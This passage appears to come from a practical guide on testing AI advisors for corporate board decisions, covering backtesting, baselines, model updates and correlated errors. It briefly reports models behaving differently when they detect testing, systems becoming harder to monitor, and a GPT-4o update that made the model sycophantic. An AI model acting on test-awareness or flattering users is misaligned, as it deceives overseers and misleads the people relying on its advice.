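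A company has an advantage over these researchers if its archive holds the original board papers. It can switch off web search and give the advisor only those papers. It can also remove names and dates. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI traders, discusses this as a way to test whether they still perform "blindfolded". Gao and colleagues caution that a model may recognize a case from subtler clues. Their recall question is a useful first check. If the advisor can say how a project turned out from its name and date alone, the company should drop that case, although an answer of "unknown" does not prove that the advisor has no knowledge of the outcome.

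Testing the advisor only on finished cases can also leak the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking a model in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question was already settled in 2025, the answer had to be "no". Similarly, if the furniture maker replays only projects with final accounts, it leaves out those still running, and an advisor that expects projects to close early will look better than it is.

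The cleanest test cases are decisions whose results came after the model's release, because suppliers' stated cutoff dates are less reliable. Paleka and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which gave its cutoff as October 2023, appeared to have information about a November meeting once they told it that its cutoff was later. *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a test of AI agents in finance, cites evidence that a model's knowledge can also effectively end months before the stated date. For a model released last month, almost no decisions will have results recent enough to use. An older model can be tested on more decisions, but it isn't the model the board will be using.

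### Changing the briefing

Changing one detail of the briefing, such as the company's cash or the order of the options, tests the advisor without needing any outcomes. Answers can vary even when nothing changes, so the company should ask each version several times. Before seeing any answers, someone should write down which changes ought to matter. Here are invented results for the factory:

| Change to the briefing | Should the advice move? | Times the AI favored building, out of 10 |
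|---|---|---|
| None | | 8 |
| List the options in a different order | No | 7 |
| Mention that the chief executive favors building | No | 10 |
| Ask "Should we drop the plan?" instead of "Should we build?" | No | 3 |
| Raise the cost from €40 million to €70 million | Yes | 8 |
| The largest customer cancels its contract | Yes | 1 |

The order of the options made no clear difference. Rewording the question did have a clear effect, since a drop from eight to three would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. The rise from eight to ten after the briefing mentioned the chief executive could easily be chance, but it would be worth checking with another thirty runs because an advisor that flatters the chief executive is dangerous.

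An AI advisor's answer can depend on how a question is worded. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked several models for advice on moral dilemmas. Most of the models leaned toward answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers turned the question around. The models also favored inaction more strongly than people did. The models were older and the dilemmas were not about business, so a company should test whether its own advisor has these biases.

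The fifth row is the hardest to interpret because the factory might still be profitable at €70 million, in which case the advice should stay the same. The finance department can work out the cost at which the factory stops being profitable, and the company can then test the advisor with costs just above and just below that figure. If the advice is the same at three times the break-even cost, the advisor isn't using the cost figure.

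The organization can also check whether the advisor's forecasts contradict each other. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) lists consistency checks among the ways to evaluate a forecaster without knowing the outcome. For example, the factory can't be more likely to open by June than by December of the same year, so if the advisor gives 60% for June and, in another conversation, 50% for December, at least one answer is wrong.

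These tests can disqualify an advisor within an afternoon, but they can't show that its judgment is good. An advisor that always recommends building unless a customer cancels would pass, because it is consistent and responds to an important fact, yet following its advice might lose the organization a lot of money.

### A simple rule to beat

The company should also score a simple forecasting rule on the same questions as any forecasts it collects. The simplest rule is to forecast the base rate, the share of similar cases in which something happened. In the earlier example of expansion projects, the base rate had a Brier score of 0.21 and the advisor had 0.17, so the advisor's error was 19% lower (1 − 0.17 ÷ 0.21 = 0.19). An advisor that scored 0.23 would be worse than the base rate, even if its explanations were excellent. For sales or wages, the rule might be that next year's growth will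 equal this year's.

Without a baseline for comparison, an organization can mistake a good year for good advice. If an AI picks shares that gain 20% while the whole market gains 20%, its owner would have done as well with an index fund. Investors call the return that comes from the market "beta" and any extra return from skill "alpha". A recent benchmark, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), concludes that such agents' returns come from the market rather than from skill. *FINCOSMOS* also cites research showing that short test periods overstate how well AI trading strategies perform.

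The rule needs a fair set of past cases, which a company planning its first foreign factory may not have. The company can use other firms' factories, but someone has to decide which firms are similar enough, and a manager who wants the project can choose the successful ones. The challenger should therefore choose the firms before anyone sees the advisor's forecast.

### Why test results may not carry over

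The advisor staff test may differ from the one directors use. A chat product adds the supplier's standing instructions to whatever the user types, and may also search the web or remember earlier conversations. A test that reaches the same model through a programming interface can leave all of this out. Testers also use the advisor differently from directors. A tester sends a complete briefing and records the first answer, while a director may argue with the advisor for an hour until it agrees.

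A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and people may not be able to tell. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of AI systems before release suggest that several of the properties that make them possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A briefing about a furniture factory probably gives a model little reason to behave differently. Still, the company should test with real briefings, in the product and on the accounts that directors use, and should score forecasts from actual board papers alongside those it collects for testing.

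### When the supplier changes the model

A test result applies to one version of a model. Paleka and colleagues note that most suppliers do not change a numbered version after its release, although they may change the instructions that accompany it. But the name in a chat product's menu can refer to successive versions.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the update made it much more inclined to flatter users and agree with them. The name in the menu stayed the same, so a company that didn't follow OpenAI's announcements had no sign that its advisor had changed. OpenAI began reversing the update three days later, but anyone who asked the model in the meantime whether to go ahead with a risky plan may have received more encouragement than the week before. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI's standard tests and a trial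 with users had looked good, but that the company had not tested specifically for flattery before release. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

Choosing a dated version gives better but incomplete protection. In May 2025, Google announced on its developer blog that requests for the March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro would now go to the May version, and that developers didn't need to do anything.

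A company can look for such changes by saving about twenty questions and asking each one ten times a month. On one question, a drop from nine recommendations to build out of ten one month to four out of ten the next would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. With twenty questions, an occasional false alarm is likely, so the company should investigate when the answers to several questions shift in the same month.

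Suppliers also retire models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. After many complaints, it restored the model for paying customers within days, then dropped it again in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Companies that used GPT-4o through the API kept access in August, which is one reason to have API access for important work.

Each time the advisor is replaced, the count of scored forecasts starts again from zero. A new version from the same supplier may resemble the old one, but the company can't assume so. If the company has notice of the change, staff can put the same questions, with outcomes not yet known, to both versions while both are available. They can then see where the versions disagree and, once the outcomes are known, which was closer.

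### When access ends

In 2026 the US Defense Department had to give up Claude, then the only large language model publicly known to run on its classified networks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes a system that mostly summarized information and could not set off a weapon, so its role was closer to an analyst's than a commander's. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out certain uses involving mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons, but the department insisted on using the software for all lawful purposes.

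On 27 February, President Trump told the government to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was labeling the company a supply-chain risk, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The Defense Department allowed six months to phase out Claude. The customer's leaders ended the arrangement in a dispute over the supplier's terms, and the staff who relied on Claude had no say in the decision or the terms.

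Installing another model was easier than the rest of the switch. Reuters reported in March that a contractor's chief executive expected security certification of a replacement system to take 12 to 18 months. Palantir, which supplies the military's Maven intelligence and targeting software, would have to rebuild parts of Maven. Some staff had gone back to searching data by hand in Excel, and others delayed the change because they hoped for a settlement.

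Users also had to unlearn habits. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people rely on machines, told Scientific American that users would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Similarly, a director who has learned to add 20% to the old advisor's cost estimates could keep doing so when the new advisor's estimates are already too high, making them less accurate.

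The move went faster than the contractor had predicted. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October. Michael said that the transition had been great and that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. He had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, so he had an interest in praising the transition. But he admitted that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind.

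The courts have not settled whether the ban will last. A judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the Pentagon considered authorized. In October, former officials asked the court to reconsider (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

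The furniture maker could lose its advisor through a price rise, the supplier's bankruptcy or new export rules, even though it is unlikely to end up in a dispute over national security. It should keep its briefings, standing instructions, saved questions and forecasts outside the supplier's system. It should also test a replacement, so that the directors don't have to choose an untested advisor in the week before a vote.

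### When to test again

The Federal Reserve and the other US agencies tie the timing of validation partly to how often and how much a model changes. They also expect banks to watch for changes in products, customers, data and markets that could make a sound model perform worse. For an AI advisor, the company can write the triggers into the inventory entry:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces or updates the model | Repeat the briefing tests and saved questions; start a new forecast record |
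| Several saved answers shift without an announcement | Ask the supplier what changed; treat the model as a new version until it explains |
| Someone changes the standing instructions, search tools or document collection | Repeat the briefing tests and saved questions |
| Staff want to use the advisor for a new kind of decision | Write new briefing tests and find a base rate for that kind of decision |
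| The advisor scores worse than the base rate over its last 50 resolved forecasts | Stop using its forecasts in board papers until someone finds the cause |
| Conditions change sharply, for example through a new tariff | Ask for new forecasts; score those made before and after the change separately |
| The company loses access or changes supplier | Complete all the tests on the replacement before it contributes to a board paper |

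The limit of 50 forecasts is a compromise, because a lower limit would catch problems sooner but would also suspend good advisors after a run of bad luck. The company should set this limit before the first forecast resolves. Otherwise, a chief executive who likes the advisor may find a reason to wait for more results.

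## Getting a second opinion whose errors differ

A company that keeps a tested replacement for its AI advisor can also consult both models about the same decision. If the models tend to make mistakes on different questions, they can correct each other. If they often make the same mistakes, their agreement will probably make the directors feel safer without making them much safer.

### How many opinions a group is worth

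Suppose N advisors each estimate the costs of a long series of projects. Each advisor's errors have the same variance, σ², a measure of how widely they scatter. The correlation between any two advisors' errors is ρ, which is 1 if the errors rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. The variance of the group's average contains N terms for the individual advisors, each equal to σ², and N(N − 1) terms for the pairs, each equal to ρσ², all divided by N²:

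variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] ÷ N² = σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] ÷ N

With n fully independent advisors, the pair terms vanish and the variance is σ² ÷ n. Setting the two results equal gives the effective number of independent opinions, which is how many independent advisors would produce an equally reliable average:

n = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Survey researchers have long used this formula to adjust for people who live close together and tend to give similar answers. The same correction reduces 120 forecasts about three projects to the equivalent of about 14 independent ones.

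Three AI models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent opinions. Ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 3.6. Each additional advisor with the same correlation helps less than the one before, and the equivalent number of independent opinions never exceeds 1 divided by the correlation.

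| Number of advisors | Worth at ρ = 0.2 | Worth at ρ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| Ceiling (1 ÷ ρ) | 5.0 | 1.3 |

The formula covers only errors that vary from question to question. If every advisor underestimates building costs by 15% each time, the average of their estimates will also be 15% too low, whatever ρ is.

### When a second advisor makes the answer worse

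Advisors are rarely equally good. Suppose the better advisor's cost estimates typically miss by σ1 = 10% and the weaker one's by σ2 = 15%. If the company gives the weaker advisor a weight of w and the better one the rest, the variance of the combined error is:

(1 − w)²σ1² + w²σ2² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ1σ2

At w = 0, the variance is σ1². Shifting a little weight to the weaker advisor changes it at a rate of 2σ1(ρσ2 − σ1), so the variance falls only if ρ is below σ1 ÷ σ2. Here that limit is 10 ÷ 15, or about 0.67. If ρ is higher, the company does better to ignore the weaker advisor's estimate than to give it any weight.

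Now suppose ρ is 0.3, well below the limit. Giving both advisors equal weight still raises the variance, from 100 to 103.75. The best weight for the weaker advisor is:

w = (σ1² − ρσ1σ2) ÷ (σ1² + σ2² − 2ρσ1σ2) = (100 − 45) ÷ (100 + 225 − 90) ≈ 0.23

That lowers the variance to about 87, so the typical miss falls from 10% to 9.3%. The economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published this way of weighting forecasts in 1969.

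Few companies know their advisors' track records well enough to choose a weight of 0.23. A plain average is easier, but it beats the better advisor only if the two are fairly close in accuracy. At ρ = 0.3, the weaker advisor's errors can be up to about 1.46 times as large as the better advisor's. At ρ = 0.77, the limit is only about 1.13 times, which helps explain why mixing a weaker forecaster into the best model's ranking made the ranking worse in the Kickstarter contest. The AI can also be the advisor worth leaving out. In simulations with a correlation of 0.75, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that the best policy was to use the human forecast alone when it was already precise.

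Averaging the advisors' forecasts looks better when a company doesn't know which advisor is stronger. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) restates the identity that the squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. If one advisor gives a 90% chance of an event, another gives 50%, and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Their average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. The average can therefore be less accurate than the better advisor, but its squared error is never higher than the expected squared error of picking one of the two at random.

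### How far AI models' errors overlap

The correlation of 0.77 is an average across models from three companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, and found that the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, but leaving out the 154 questions where this was most suspected barely changed the average. Spiro puts the effective number for the three models at about 1.3, but the formula gives 1.2 for three and approaches 1.3 only as more such models are added.

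These are old models, and Spiro's prompt asked for a bare number, without research or explanation. But better models' errors do not necessarily overlap less. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, most of them on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have given 33%. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies.

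When models share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option in 87% of cases on average.

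In *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026), Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether combining many answers improves accuracy. They put yes-or-no questions to five open models 25 times each, then combined the answers using a simple majority, votes weighted by the models' stated confidence, and a method that favors answers more popular than the voters predicted. No method consistently beat a single answer, and on 100 forecasting questions all of them did about as well as guessing. The models ranged from small to fairly large, but none was among today's leading models.

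The same researchers also gave different models strings of 32 random characters and asked them to pick A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, so shared knowledge could not produce agreement, yet some pairs of models had a correlation as high as 0.35. Part of the overlap therefore seems to come from how the models work, in addition to their training data.

Voting works better when wrong answers tend to differ. A model that makes an arithmetic mistake can arrive at any of a thousand numbers, so two models with the same answer are probably both right. On such reasoning problems, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) took 12 candidate solutions from one model and found that agreement among several different models identified the correct one better than a single model acting as a checker. When a strategic question has only two options, models can easily choose the same wrong one, so their agreement is weaker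 evidence.

### Shared surprise and hard questions

Forecasters' errors can be correlated even when neither has overlooked anything, so a correlation of 0.77 does not mean that the models made the same mistakes 77% of the time. Suppose two forecasters answer 50% to every question, and half of the events happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but each misses by 50 percentage points every time, in the same direction as the other, so their errors have a correlation of 1.

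A forecast's error has two parts: how far the forecast was from the best probability anyone could have given at the time, and how far that probability was from the outcome. Every forecaster shares the second part. Spiro's results allow a rough estimate of its size. On the same questions, the Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.084 and the models averaged about 0.175. If the community's forecasts were the best possible, the shared part would make up 0.084 ÷ 0.175 = 48% of the models' squared error, and the models' errors would have a correlation of about 0.48 even if their own mistakes were unrelated.

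The measured correlation is higher, so the models' own mistakes must overlap too:

(0.77 × 0.175 − 0.084) ÷ (0.175 − 0.084) ≈ 0.56

With an overlap of 0.56, three models are worth about 1.4 independent opinions for catching each other's mistakes, instead of 1.2. The true overlap could be larger, because the community was not perfect, or smaller, because the community may have had newer information than the models.

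The figure of 0.2 for people is also uncertain. Spiro cites earlier research that typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but that research did not use these 568 questions. When people answer the same yes-or-no questions, an unexpected outcome pushes their errors in the same direction too, so ten people may be worth fewer than 3.6 independent opinions.

Differences in question difficulty also make models' errors correlate. Suppose two models both answer every easy question correctly and get 60% of the hard ones right, independently of each other, and half of the questions are hard. Each model is wrong on 20% of questions, and both are wrong on 8%. If their errors were unrelated across the whole test, both would be wrong on only 4%. The correlation between their errors is 0.25, and it arises only because the hard questions are hard for both.

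Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed test results like those used by Kim's team, which also included Garg. When they added each question's difficulty to the baseline for how often independent models should agree, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that every model misses because of a shared blind spot looks like a hard one. When they analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the overlap almost vanished, and it reappeared as they added other companies' models. They recommend giving a reason for the choice of baseline, including varied models, and checking whether the conclusion holds with a different baseline.

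The right baseline depends on the decision. A company that wants a second AI to catch the first one's mistakes can use the raw overlap in their errors, because a shared mistake goes uncaught whatever its cause. A company choosing between a second AI and a person needs to know whether the questions that are hard for AI models are also hard for people, which requires scoring both on the same questions.

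### What agreement is worth

A company that scores forecasts can measure the overlap between two advisors with a simple count. Here are invented results for two models on 120 yes-or-no questions:

| | Second advisor right | Second advisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First advisor right | 74 | 16 |
| First advisor wrong | 10 | 20 |

The first advisor is wrong on 30 questions, or 25%. When the two advisors agree, they are wrong on 20 of 94 questions, or 21%, so their agreement is only slightly reassuring. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 9 questions, and only one in eight of their shared answers would be wrong.

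Disagreement is more useful. The advisors disagree on 26 questions, and the first advisor is wrong on 10 of them, or 38%. A company with time to investigate all 26 thoroughly could catch a third of the first advisor's mistakes. It should not simply switch to the second advisor's answers, which are wrong on the other 16.

Current models disagree often enough for a second opinion to matter. Jordanova (2026), in a study for a fact-checking company, asked five leading models to rate real claims on a five-point scale from true to false. The models did not reach consensus on 63% of 997 claims, and on 23% the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. The study measured agreement, not accuracy, so it doesn't conflict with the evidence that models tend to share errors when they are wrong.

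### Repeated mistakes in one company and shared ones across an industry

When an organization adds up several estimates, correlated errors make the total less predictable. Suppose the furniture maker uses an AI to estimate the costs of twelve projects, and each estimate is typically off by €100,000. If the errors are unrelated, some cancel out, and the total is typically off by about €346,000 (√12 × €100,000). If the correlation between the errors is 0.7, the total is typically off by about €1.02 million. A finance director who assumes the errors are unrelated will set aside only about a third of the reserve the company needs.

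A repeated mistake is at least easier to find and fix. After several projects overrun for the same reason, the company can correct every later estimate. It cannot correct for a mistake its rivals share in this way, because it may not know which AI advisor they use. LTCM's imitators created this kind of danger by holding much the same portfolio.

Shared advice can also do harm when nothing unusual happens, even if it is better than the advice it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or buy a ranking from an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

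Suppose the algorithm ranks the candidates A, C, B, while the staff at one of the two firms rank B first. If that firm follows its staff and the other uses the algorithm, they hire B and A. If both use the algorithm, they hire A and C, even though B may have been better than C.

The proof starts with an algorithm that is exactly as accurate as each firm's staff. The firm that chooses first does equally well with either, but the firm that chooses second does better with its own staff, provided the rankings meet a condition that holds in several standard models. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm always gets the algorithm's second choice. If it uses its own staff instead, it gets their first choice unless the other firm has already picked that person, and an independent first choice is better on average than a second choice.

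As the algorithm improves, its extra accuracy eventually makes up exactly for the disadvantage of sharing it, so a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with either method. But a rival with the algorithm takes the best candidate more often than one that relies on its staff, so when both firms use it, both are worse off than if neither had it. If the algorithm improves slightly more, each firm will prefer it whatever the other does, and both will still be worse off.

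These invented figures show the average value of the person a firm hires:

| | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 10.6 | 9.6 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and get 9.6 instead of 10. This 4% loss matches an example that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated for three candidates. In their example with three firms, the loss was much smaller (0.551 versus 0.552). If the algorithm is far more accurate than the staff, both firms gain from sharing it. Under one common model of ranking errors, sharing has no effect. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

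Firms can also reduce the loss without giving up the algorithm. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that the total result can improve greatly if firms using a shared ranking take account of their competitors instead of all pursuing the top names. A furniture maker that suspects its rivals use the same AI to pick outside designers could make its first offer to the fifth designer on the list, who may have no other offers.

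Using a different model from one's rivals may not be enough. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen AI model to screen real résumés and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were surely unsuitable for the job, so the gap does not measure error. But if the models overlooked a few good applicants, a firm that reads some rejected résumés itself could hire them without competition.

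### Which remedies reduce the overlap

Asking the same model again, the easiest remedy, hardly helps. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small Llama model bet against each other on general-knowledge questions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 40 copies were equivalent to hardly more. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy answering alone.

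Begin and colleagues trace much of the overlap to preference training, in which developers train a model toward the answers that raters prefer. When they compared models before and after this step, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in one pair with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a pair with 70 billion. The larger model also became much more accurate, so it would not make sense for a company to avoid the overlap by choosing a model without this training. The test targets common misconceptions, which may exaggerate the correlation, and its questions did not ask for real forecasts.

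Errors have more chance to cancel out when a model estimates quantities, because one copy can be too high and another too low. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) found that averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the error by only 1.7%. Averaging unbiased, independent answers would have reduced it by at least 74%. It used 2.5 million answers from 15 small and medium-sized open models to questions that people can only estimate. Copies of a model varied independently around its usual answer to each question, but that usual answer was wrong, and averaging cannot correct it. When the copies read each other's answers and revised their own over three rounds, their disagreement fell by 93% and the shared error stayed the same. A board watching this debate might take the growing agreement as evidence that the answer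 was right.

Three other remedies change the advisor. A company can raise the model's temperature setting, which makes its word choice more random; assign it roles such as skeptic or lawyer; or add a model from another family. The table combines results from Begin's general-knowledge questions, Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimates, and *Social Chain of Thought* (2026), which measured errors in medical diagnosis.

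| Remedy | General knowledge | Estimates | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the temperature | ρ from 0.60 to 0.45, but accuracy fell 4.4 points | Team error changed by about 1% at most | ρ from 0.69 to 0.68 |
| Assign different roles | ρ from 0.60 to 0.44, with no loss of accuracy | No clear effect after correction for multiple tests | ρ from 0.69 to 0.65 |
| Mix model families | ρ from 0.68 to 0.40 | Error fell 6.6%, but no mixture beat the best model | Not tested here |

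Mixing model families has the most consistent effect, although the starting points differ and most of the models are small. The case for raising a model's temperature is the weakest, since Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that doing so changed the model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

The benefit of assigning roles is harder to judge. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) had copies of a model act as advocate, skeptic and domain expert and judge whether a text supported a claim. The correlation between the skeptic's errors and the advocate's was 0.29 on one set of claims and 0.98 on another. The advocate's and expert's errors overlapped heavily on every set, so in a majority vote those two could outvote the skeptic even when it had noticed something they missed. If the furniture maker assigns a skeptic, someone should read its objections instead of counting its vote.

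The best evidence on newer models comes from Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a model specially trained for forecasting on 113 Metaculus questions, and scored every permitted way of combining five forecasts. The best combination used four of the five models. Grok 4 was the third most accurate on its own, but leaving it out lowered the combined score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other.

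Those figures are only indicative because the test had so few questions, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The method is still useful. A company that has a good advisor should look for a second one that is nearly as accurate and often disagrees with it, even if a third model scores higher. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) offers theoretical support for this. The most accurate models would make the best group if their errors were independent, but when errors are correlated, a group with lower average accuracy can do better.

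### Different material and different people

A second model cannot correct for a fact missing from the briefing both models read. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyzes a similar problem in training data mathematically. If an error comes from chance in training, retraining the model on the same data can help. But if the data contains no one from a small group of well-qualified applicants, every model trained on it may reject the same qualified applicant, and only more data will fix that.

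Giving advisors different material addresses this directly. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that AI agents who each receive part of the evidence avoid herding and revise their views more than agents who all read the same thing. It also reports that discussion between different models improved accuracy, while discussion between copies of one model did not. In separate experiments, *one axis no brake* found that when most agents start out wrong, adding more agents or more kinds of models does not correct the group's error, but giving the agents new information before they revise their answers does help. Neither result includes a correlation to compare with those in the table, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

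For the factory, one AI could work from the company's briefing while another, given no internal papers, researches how foreign furniture factories in Poland have fared. The two could even be the same model. If the second AI finds a shortage of skilled workers that isn't in the briefing, the company has learned something it could not have learned from another reading of the briefing. Each advisor lacks facts that the other has, so someone needs to combine their findings afterward.

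A person's errors may differ more from an AI's than a second AI's errors would. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared several models' forecasts with prediction market prices and found correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41 between the sizes of the models' errors and the market's. These figures are not directly comparable with Spiro's 0.77, which also counts the direction of each error, but they suggest that models and markets make their largest errors on partly different questions. Different errors were not enough to make a model a good forecaster, though, as the model whose errors overlapped least with the market's did poorly on the most uncertain questions.

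AI models learn from what people write, so they may also share people's biases. Spiro found that before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters and the models tended to be too optimistic about the same kinds of events, such as new technology. That comparison used only five categories, too few to be sure. Spiro also used 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT was released to check whether the Metaculus community then moved toward the models' views. The community did, but only about as much as one would expect if it and the models were both moving toward the truth. The test would have missed a small influence more often than not, and Metaculus forecasters are more skilled and probably more independent than most employees.

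The production manager and the retired factory director can add more than another forecaster could, because they know things that are not in any document the AI has read. But if they read the AI's recommendation before forming their own views, they may repeat its mistake, and the company will wrongly count their agreement as a second opinion.

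## Preserving disagreement among the people who decide

A board can lose its independent opinions even if no one forbids disagreement. Each of the furniture maker's five directors may have a sensible reason to go along with the AI's recommendation.

### Information cascades

Two economics papers from 1992 showed how this can happen among people who reason correctly: Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In their models, people face the same choice one after another. Each has some private information and can see what earlier people chose, but not what they knew. Once the earlier choices are stronger evidence than any one person's information, everyone who follows copies them, and their choices add no new information. For example, a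 hundred people may queue outside a restaurant because the first two happened to pick it.

An AI's recommendation can start such an information cascade immediately. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and each director on 70%, their errors are independent, and either answer is equally likely before anyone looks into a question. The AI recommends building a factory, but the first director's own information points against it. The AI's answer gives odds of 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, in favor of building, and the director's information gives odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.33 to 1, against. Combined, the odds are 4 ÷ 2.33, or about 1.7 to 1, in favor. The AI is probably right (63%), so the director votes to build.

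The second director realizes that the first would have voted to build in any case, so she learns nothing from the vote and faces the same calculation, as do the other three. All five vote to build, even if they all had reasons not to. If they had shared those reasons, they would have found that the AI had only a 5.5% chance of being right.

In laboratory versions of this game, people follow others less readily than the theory predicts. Georg Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) pooled 13 experiments and found that when participants would have done best to go against their own information, they did so less than half the time. Such stubbornness hurts the person a little but helps the group, because others can learn what a stubborn director knows from her vote.

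### Hidden profiles

Directors who talk to each other can escape a cascade, but only if they mention things the others don't know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether groups do this. Groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of the groups picked the best candidate. Other groups had the same facts between them, but each member saw only some of the best candidate's strengths. Fewer than a quarter of those groups picked the best candidate.

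Psychologists call it a hidden profile when the information needed for a decision is divided among a group's members. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members each had all of it.

Widely known facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. If each of five directors has an independent 30% chance of bringing up any fact they know, a fact known to all five has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of coming up. A fact known to only one of them has a 30% chance. Even if it does come up, nobody else can confirm it, so it may carry less weight.

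An AI's recommendation adds weight to what everyone already knows. Suppose the board paper gives three reasons to build a factory, and each of the five directors privately knows a different reason not to. One has heard that a large customer may leave, another that the proposed site floods. Each director knows three reasons for building and one against, although together they know three for and five against. An AI working from the board paper has only the three reasons for building.

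### The personal cost of objecting

A director may also know something, realize that it matters, and still keep quiet. The psychologist Irving Janis described this in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He used "groupthink" to describe members of a close group wanting to agree so much that they stop examining alternatives. One of his cases was the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, had objected to the plan in writing but said little in the decisive meetings, and later reproached himself for it. Janis chose most of his cases because they ended badly, and later tests of the full theory have had mixed results.

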